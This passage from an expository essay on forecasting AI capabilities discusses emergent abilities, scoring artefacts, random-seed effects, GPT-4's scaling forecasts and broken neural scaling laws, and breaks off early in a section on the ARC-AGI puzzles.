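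The biological requirements remain untested. More than 90 percent of the computation in Cotra's evolution estimate comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems presumably contributed little to human intelligence. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, and that her result barely changes if she keeps only the human brain comparison with a horizon of hours to days. That is good evidence that the worms did not distort the median, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint that a brain-sized model is the wrong basis for the estimate.

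Karnofsky made a weaker claim on his blog, Cold Takes, that most of these disputes don't affect. He wrote that if the trends continue, developers will probably be able to afford even the most demanding of Cotra's training runs this century. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate of about 10⁴³ operations for the evolution of the human brain, which is 20 powers of ten more than GPT-3's training used. Training compute would reach that level in 50 years if it grew by 0.4 powers of ten a year, and in 25 years if it grew by 0.8.

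## GPT-3 and arithmetic: abrupt skills under a smooth average

Cotra's method depended on a link between the compute used to train a model and what the model can do. Researchers had already measured that link for loss by 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a range of sizes, and loss fell along a power law as the models grew. Accuracy on three-digit addition, however, rose abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues report that no version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent.

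Loss fell smoothly as the models grew. OpenAI researchers had estimated that it falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.076. At that rate, loss falls 16 percent between 600 million and 6 billion parameters, while accuracy on addition hardly improves, and 18 percent between 13 billion and 175 billion, while accuracy rises from 8 percent to 80 percent.

Google's program-writing models improved very little as they grew about a hundredfold. When their size then doubled to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 percent to 13. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a larger gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, where guessing would give 25, and the version with 280 billion scored 60. But these model sizes differ more than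 fortyfold, so the scores don't show how sudden the change was.

### Skills that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these jumps their usual name, emergent abilities, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extending a scaling law from small models.

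The scale at which a skill appears varies between families of models. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, five times as much. Since GPT-3, the compute used in the largest training runs has taken a little over a year to grow fivefold, so a forecaster who knew exactly where the skill had appeared in one company's models could still have been off by a year for another's.

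Experts also misread flat performance curves. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM also failed at 62 billion parameters but beat chance at 540 billion, without any such redesign.

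A technique can fail in small models and still work in large ones. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it in those with about 100 billion. A researcher who tried either technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

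### Five digits that all have to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If *L* is the loss per token, the model gives the correct token a probability of

*p* = e^(−*L*).

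If an answer counts as correct only when all *k* of its tokens are correct, accuracy is then about *p*^*k*. So even if *p* rises smoothly as models grow, accuracy can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

Take an answer with five digits.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 3 percent |
| 80 percent | 1 | 33 percent |
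| 90 percent | 0.5 | 59 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.25 | 77 percent |

A model that gets 20 percent of digits right would get about 3 in 10,000 five-digit answers entirely right. Raising per-digit accuracy from 20 to 50 percent removes one and a half wrong digits from the average answer, and so does raising it from 50 to 80 percent. But the first improvement adds about 3 percentage points to the share of answers that are entirely right, while the second adds about 30.

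The calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent, but a missed carry, for instance, can make the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and his co-authors concede that the assumption is untrue and use the formula only to reproduce the general shape of the published curves.

They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or change to reach the correct answer. On this measure, the models improved fairly smoothly with no sudden jumps. They also wrote more test questions, because a model that answers 3 in 10,000 questions correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance.

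For other model families, the analysis had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several rules, so the high share is not simply a result of researchers using those two rules for nearly every task.

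If the objection is right, a forecaster can predict the jump by extrapolating the accuracy per digit and raising it to the fifth power. But raising it to the fifth power also magnifies any error in the forecast. If the forecast is 90 percent per digit, give or take 5 points, the score for whole answers could be anywhere from 44 to 77 percent.

### Whole answers and partial credit

Someone using a model to add up an invoice needs every digit to be right. For that person, an improvement from 3 percent to 77 percent accuracy turns a useless model into a fairly useful one, even if a more lenient scoring rule shows a smoother change. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add that edit distance is a strange way to measure arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and the model writes 2,724, only one digit needs editing, but the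 answer is off by 7,000. They also object that the graphs from the larger tests use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest.

Another reply is that some jumps remain under more lenient scoring. Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves in 2022, when they found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models that scored close to chance. But many emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct. Berti and colleagues also list tasks that show a sharp rise even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation and questions about the chemical elements. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a scoring rule that gives partial credit can still be far from linear.

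The usual smooth alternative for multiple-choice tests is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used it. But the survey describes an experiment by Du and colleagues in which jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese test remained under the Brier score.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On some tests, models of every size scored near random until their loss fell below a particular value, after which their scores rose. This is encouraging for forecasters because loss is the measure they can predict. But they would still have to find that value, which became apparent only after a model had passed it. Loss is also not always a reliable guide to ability, since Elhady and colleagues found two models that predicted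 text equally well but had very different abilities.

### Steep curves and wrong options

Much of the early evidence came from a few models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. If a score rises from 10 to 90 percent as compute grows tenfold, and the available models are also tenfold apart in compute, the rise will look like a sudden jump.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families to get more data points. They looked at four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With the added points, the jumps became smooth but steep S-curves. Using only weaker models, some of them barely better than chance, they could often predict where stronger ones would start to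 succeed. Their formulas, which they published in advance, held up well on 20 models released later.

The predictions of these scores used a measure of general ability based on each model's results on standard tests. Training compute worked much less well as a predictor because some developers get far more from the same compute than others. This shows that one score can be predicted from others, but a forecaster who wants to know what next year's models will do still has to predict those other scores.

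Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation of a test score step by step, in five model families and on twelve benchmarks. The calculation begins with the probability that a model gives the correct answer out of everything it might write. This probability is closely related to loss and improves steadily with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of this probability was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions.

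At the next step, which compares the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share of questions with such a high correlation fell to 40 percent. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 3 percent and its nearest rival 2 percent, with the rest going to text that isn't on the list. If a larger model gives them 6 and 7 percent, it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct answer has doubled. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change, which scaling laws for loss don't cover.

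The Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument, since a smoother scoring rule may remove a jump from a graph without making the next point easier to predict.

### Luck in training

Since 2025 the dispute has moved towards what happens inside individual training runs. Each run starts from random parameter values and processes its data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model of each size, so most scaling curves have one seed per point.

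In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A curve based on one model of each size could therefore show a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

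The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss. They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters after randomizing its last layers and retraining 80 copies on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU data, most copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent, only some copies learned the format, and with more than 20 percent, all of them did. Yet the copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster. A model three times the size learned the format reliably from the 10 percent mix.

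Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when skills appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many intermediate versions, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model of the two largest sizes eventually learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

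The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, the earlier version could do most of what the later one could. A scoring rule seems unlikely to produce that result. However, the models were very small and the tasks simple, and nobody trains the largest models hundreds of times to measure how much their results depend on chance.

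Other recent evidence suggests that some jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Berti and colleagues describe a jump, visible in the loss, that Gu and colleagues found when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even if it had seen each fact thousands of times.

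By contrast, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. The survey treats this as support for gradual improvement. But pooling thousands of models would hide sudden jumps if they occurred at different sizes in different model families, as the jumps in arithmetic did for GPT-3 and LaMDA.

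Zhao and colleagues' result is the most useful for forecasting because it shows that both camps are partly right. Near the threshold, a single model either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of having it can rise smoothly. Even a forecaster who knew the next model's size, data and training method could then give only a probability that it would have the skill. Luck matters much less further above the threshold, where nearly every run succeeds. Whether developers can find such thresholds with cheaper runs is a separate question that affects how they plan large ones.

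### How abrupt steps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how loss can be smooth if skills arrive suddenly. They suppose that a model learns a long list of separate facts and skills, called quanta, and that it either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful ones first. The *k*-th quantum on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to

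*k*^(−(*α* + 1)),

where *α* is a positive constant, so each quantum matters less often than the one before.

A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one. The total of these errors is proportional to the summed shares of all later quanta, which is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, *N*. The avoidable loss therefore falls as *N*^(−*α*), a power law like the ones researchers measure, even though the curve is made up entirely of steps, one for each quantum learned.

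The steps in the loss soon become too small to see. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, the hundredth quantum matters for about one prediction in 1,900, and the ten-thousandth for about one in 270,000. Learning such a rare quantum could greatly improve a model's performance on some narrow task without visibly changing its loss.

They checked the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each puzzle, a network had to tell whether three particular digits out of 100 binary digits added up to an odd or an even number. The networks' loss on any one puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different puzzles, and the average loss followed a power law.

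The theory fits real language less well. For some tokens in ordinary text, loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most predictions use many quanta at once, but they admit it might be simpler to assume that the underlying learning is gradual. They also tried to find quanta by grouping predictions that seemed to use the same parts of a small model. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory implies −1.08. Since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

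If the model is right, it may be possible to forecast a specific capability by estimating how often that skill would help to predict the training text. Rarer skills should arrive later. The estimate is difficult for a skill that no language model has yet, and a task that needs several quanta becomes possible only after a language model has learned all of them.

### When skills share a cause

Averages of many skills are easier to predict than single skills only if the skills are reasonably independent. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, and a model has an even chance of having learned each of them by a certain date. If they are independent, the share it has learned has a standard deviation of

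√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

A forecaster can expect a score of 50 percent, give or take 5, while any one skill remains a coin toss.

If one cause determines whether the model learns all 100 skills or none, the expected score is still 50 percent, but the actual score will be 0 or 100, and the average is exactly as hard to predict as a single skill. Even a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair of skills raises the standard deviation of the score from 5 points to 12. Adding more skills to the test then barely helps, just as adding more AI laboratories barely helps when they all copy one another.

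MMLU seems to be a case of this. It averages scores across 57 subjects, which should have smoothed out jumps in individual subjects, but the average still jumped. According to Wei and colleagues, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest versions, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. All 57 subjects use the same multiple-choice format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to that format. A model that can't answer multiple-choice questions will fail both law and mathematics, however much it knows about them.

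Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues found that a single component, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. Larger models are better at most things, so their scores would share a component even if every departure from the forecast were independent. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't by itself show that averaging fails. A forecaster needs to know whether skills that arrive early do so together, and the figure doesn't separate that from general improvement with size.

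Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent for simplicity, but thought a hierarchy in which some depend on others might be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their model with a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another. The Domino model's predictions seem closer to published scaling laws under some conditions, but it fails in at least one case. Dependence between skills can make an average much less predictable. If 50 of the 100 skills in the example all depend on the same earlier skill and are learned together, the standard deviation of the score rises from 5 points to 25, even though the other 50 remain independent.

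## Predicting a large training run from smaller ones

Developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest training runs. They therefore train a series of much smaller models first, plot how the scores change with compute, and extend the curve to the planned run. Few forecasters of AI capabilities are in a better position, because developers choose the data and the training method, can keep both the same across runs, and learn how accurate the forecast was when the large run ends.

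### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. The first was for the model's final loss. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any early results from that run. To measure loss it used its own program code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss came out very close to the forecast.

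Loss changes slowly as compute grows, so a 10 percent error in the exponent *b* has little effect on the prediction, even when extrapolating over four powers of ten. Ten thousand times the compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 37 percent if *b* is 0.05 and by 40 percent if *b* is 0.055.

The second forecast concerned a specific capability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask for short functions in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

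−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*).

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts and *k* is 0.2. The formula then gives pass rates of about 5, 16 and 31 percent for models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. A plot of the pass rate would show a nearly flat line that suddenly starts to climb, even though its logarithm follows a simple rule throughout. The exponent *k* matters much more here than it does for loss. With 1,000 times the compute, the pass rate is 20 percent if *k* is 0.15 and 44 percent if *k* is 0.25.

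OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group.

This prediction succeeded on a test in which the model has to write a working program, so there were no wrong answer options to complicate the score. But the method worked only for problems that every small model could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because zero has no logarithm and very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI had therefore forecast how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems its small models could already solve occasionally.

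The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score most people quote. A model that solves one problem 1 percent of the time and another 81 percent of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves each 9 percent of the time, but its average pass rate is 41 percent rather than 9 percent.

OpenAI gave an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one such task, hindsight neglect, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether it was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds, but a model can go wrong by judging the bet by its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the trend from earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still.

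OpenAI did not publish forecasts for the exams GPT-4 became known for, where progress was very uneven. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored around the 10th percentile on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored around the 90th. On the American Advanced Placement exams, where the top mark is 5, the calculus mark rose from 1 to 4 but the English literature mark stayed at 2. In competitive programming, both models ranked below the 5th percentile. Outsiders could not have made their own forecasts, because OpenAI kept the model's size, training compute and data secret.

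### How many tasks follow a simple law

OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, so its report can't tell anyone how often the method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a wider set. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study whose researchers had trained models of several sizes on several large collections of text. For each task they checked whether the score followed a simple curve,

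*y* = *a* × e^(*c* × *L*) + *b*,

where *L* is the model's loss on text that it did not see in training.

Scores did so on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss improved, some rose and fell in turn, some were too noisy to extrapolate, and some had no visible trend. The rest rose along an S-curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Schaeffer and colleagues had already traced some of this difficulty to the incorrect answer choices in multiple-choice tests.

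The 39 percent figure depends a good deal on how researchers run their experiments. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three had noticeably different curves in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies had used different numbers of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend, but only because its models were too similar in loss. The first study covered a wider range and did find a trend. Researchers might therefore count more tasks as regular if they tested models that span more sizes.

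Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of conversational questions, RedPajama seemed to give better scores for the same loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on program code. A developer using these comparisons to choose training data could pick either collection, depending on which text they used to measure loss.

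Lourie and colleagues counted close fits, but a curve can match every past point and still miss the next. Their figure of 39 percent may therefore overstate how often these laws forecast well. They caution that their data come from only two projects and that better techniques may make these laws more reliable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. When models are trained on the same data, those with the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. A developer can then forecast loss and use it to predict capabilities. But a developer that changes its data between one generation of models and the next can no longer rely on the old relationship. Models with similar losses can also differ in ability near a threshold, as did the copies that Zhao and colleagues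 retrained on MMLU questions.

### Following an expert's solution

Loss covers every kind of text at once, while a benchmark score records only whether the model succeeded. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure between the two. They run a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger AI model) through the model they want to assess. At each token, they record how well the model predicted the expert's next token, for example whether it was among the model's five most likely ones. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give the right steps a high probability once it has read the steps before them.

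Patel and colleagues combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 measures. With so many, one will usually fit past data well by luck. To guard against this, they fitted each measure to the first half of the available data and kept the one that best predicted the second half before making the real forecast.

They tested the forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published many versions saved during training. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. They compared forecasts based on the new measures with forecasts based on loss and on compute. The table gives the average error and five of the ten results, in percentage points.

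| Benchmark | Expert-solution measure | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The new measure's average error is less than half that of either alternative, but it had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable to the best method on the other five, which overstates its results on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. A forecaster looking at the early data would have had trouble telling which method to trust. On HellaSwag, for example, all three curves fitted the first 80,000 steps well, but two then missed by about 10 points.

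The test was also easier than the one OpenAI faced. Patel and colleagues predicted later stages of a single run, and they say nobody yet knows whether the same pattern holds between models of different sizes. They seem to have predicted final accuracy from the measure's actual value at the end of training, which a real forecast would also have to predict. In a separate test, they extrapolated the measure itself to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3 percent of its range. They have not yet extrapolated accuracy on hard reasoning problems or on long tasks in which a model acts on its own.

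The approach works better for comparing models than for predicting a score. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six difficult benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science, and tested the ranking on benchmarks they had not used to build it. The correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. They also used tiny models to predict which of two collections of training text would produce the better billion-parameter model. They were right for more than 85 percent of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Developers often need to know only which of two options is better, but the comparison does not show what the better model will be able to do.

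### Power laws with breaks

Tasks whose scores stay flat and then shoot up are the ones for which a developer would most like a warning. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that covers them. They join several power laws end to end, as straight lines on logarithmic axes, and call each place where the slope changes a break. With one break, the formula is

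*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁ × *f*).

Here *y* is usually an error rate or a loss, and *x* is whatever the developer increases, such as model size or the number of training examples. *a* is the floor, *b* sets the height of the curve, and *c*₀ is the slope of the first line. The break lies at *x* = *d*, and *c*₁ is the change in slope there. The smaller *f* is, the sharper the break. Each further break multiplies the curve by another factor of the same form.

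Far below the break, the last factor is almost 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law. Far above it, the factor is close to (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*₁), so the curve follows a second power law with a different slope. A negative *c*₁ can make the error rise for a while, which an ordinary power law cannot do.

The formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a good fit to past data means little. They therefore judged it by how well it predicted larger runs left out of the fit. It beat four simpler formulas on 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. In one case it accurately predicted results at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fitted data, so distance alone evidently does not make extrapolation fail.

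Extrapolation can fail over even a very short distance when the curve has a sharp break. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small network of the kind used in language models to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size to remove the effects of luck. The break came at about 415 examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the runs used to fit it included some with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as at the break. By then, the improvement a forecaster would have wanted to predict was already under way.

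They then checked whether the remaining noise was to blame by generating noiseless data from the fitted formula. They still needed points up to at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was.

The formula shows why. Suppose the slope steepens by 2 at the break. The table lists how far the curve has dropped below the first power law at various distances from the break, ignoring the floor.

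| Scale compared with the break | Gradual break (*f* = 1) | Sharp break (*f* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 17 percent | too small to measure |
| Half | 56 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Nine tenths | 72 percent | 6 percent |
| Twice | 89 percent | 75 percent |

Runs at a tenth of the scale can reveal a gradual break. But a developer halfway to a sharp break would have to measure the error to within 0.02 percent to notice anything, and ordinary differences between runs are far larger than that.

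Caballero and colleagues concluded that forecasters can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break in a curve only if the largest run in the fit is not too far below the break, even if they have unlimited runs to average. They also concluded that no existing method can predict the curve after another sharp break that lies well beyond the largest run. Data from well before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what follows it, so a long record of small runs may add little.

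A forecast might at least give a wider range. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on artificial scaling curves to estimate the uncertainty of each extrapolation. They point out that a flat early curve is ambiguous, since the model may have stopped improving or may not yet have begun. But when performance is still improving at the last observed point, their artificial curves never include a later break in the trend. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a break, so allowing for it would make the forecasts too vague to be useful. This choice is sensible for most curves, but it means that the stated range doesn't account for a later break, which a developer may be worried about.

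They did allow for reversals when performance is getting worse, because such curves have usually turned around eventually. That rule would have helped with hindsight neglect, but no one could have used it to predict with any confidence that GPT-4 would be the model to reverse the trend.

### Approaching a break from more than one side

The 2022 formula covers one quantity at a time, but model size, data and training time usually change together. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, including settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The new formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Most of its competitors were simplified versions of the same formula, which makes this record a little less impressive. The two formulas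 from earlier work did not come first on any task.

Their hardest example was sparse parity, the kind of odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues used, here with four relevant digits among 40. For the first few hundred training steps, neither the network's loss nor its error rate improves visibly. The new formula still predicted the later results accurately from averages of more than 100 runs. But when Caballero and colleagues repeated the exercise with noise-free simulated data, the fitted runs still had to come close enough to each break, so more variables and better data had not removed the earlier limit.

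The new work does change what "close" means. With several quantities, a break is a boundary rather than a single point, and its position in model size can depend on the number of training steps. Suppose a model reaches the boundary when its number of parameters times the square of its number of training steps hits a certain value. A model with a hundredth of the parameters would then reach it after ten times as many steps, using a tenth of the compute. A developer could find the break with the small model before paying for the large one. If the boundary instead depends on parameters times steps, the small model needs as much compute as the large one to reach it. Some breaks in the formula depend on only one quantity, and if that quantity is model size, extra training can't get a small model past them.

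### Forecasting the chance of success

The curves for addition and sparse parity are averages over hundreds of runs. A developer that trains one large model gets a single result, which may be far from the average. Zhao and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed, and near the threshold the networks split into a group that performed well and a group that performed badly.

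Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a counting task with sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60. They plotted a separate scaling curve for each random seed. With one seed, accuracy stayed low and then jumped as the networks grew, while with another it climbed in a nearly straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes, so each point on a curve is a new random draw.

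Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the chances of learning a skill are 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. There is a 72 percent chance that every model up to some size will fail and every larger one will succeed, which looks like a sharp threshold. There is a 27 percent chance that some model will fail where a smaller one succeeded, which looks like a reversal of the trend. Both patterns can appear even though the underlying chances rise steadily with size.

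Luck may therefore explain some of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks grew because fewer of them succeeded, but average accuracy among the successful networks kept rising.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the two parts separately. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, *s* the average score of successful runs and *u* the average score of failed ones, then

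average score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

For addition, a run counted as successful if it got more than 20 percent of the long sums right. Both *s* and *p* rose gradually with model size over most of the range. A developer could extrapolate *p* from small models and estimate, for example, that the next model has a 70 percent chance of learning the skill.

This works only if *p* is already above zero. Zhao and colleagues found that single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When they increased the number of layers from two to three, very successful runs appeared abruptly. Below that minimum, even hundreds of failed runs can't be used to estimate how far away success is. Averaging many runs also doesn't always produce a gradual curve. The four-digit addition results of Caballero and colleagues still had a sharp break when averaged over more than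 1,000 runs at each size.

Above the minimum, rare successes can give an early warning that a developer would miss with a single run. If 1 percent of small models learn a skill, a developer that trains ten of them has a 90 percent chance of seeing no success at all. With 200, that chance falls to 13 percent. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of *p* when it is near a half, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Developers can afford hundreds of runs only for models much smaller than the one they want to forecast, so they still have to extrapolate *p* across a large difference in size.

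A forecast that the large model has a 70 percent chance of learning a skill is also hard to check, because neither success nor failure would show that the number was wrong. The developer would have to make forecasts for many skills and see whether the model learned about 70 percent of those given a 70 percent chance. Skills that share a cause, as the MMLU subjects do, would count as only a few independent tests.

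## ARC-AGI: when a new method changes the trend

Developers who forecast a large training run from smaller ones can use the same method for all of them. People who forecast the whole field cannot hold the method fixed, because a laboratory may find a different way to train or run models at any time. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests show unusually clearly how such a change affects a trend. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019.

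Each puzzle in that version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people find the puzzles easy. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help very little.

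### From 0 to 5 percent in four years

Language models did badly. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the tests and a yearly contest. GPT-4 scored close to zero, despite its high mark on the simulated bar exam. Chollet thinks a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text and runs the one that best matches the prompt. That would be enough for a bar exam, which resembles a lot of existing text, but not for a puzzle whose rule is new.

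The slow trend was specific to language models, and other software had done much better. Programs that tried huge numbers of grid operations had scored up to 50 percent years earlier. By the end of 2024, many low-compute contest entries combined could solve 81 percent of the contest's private puzzles.

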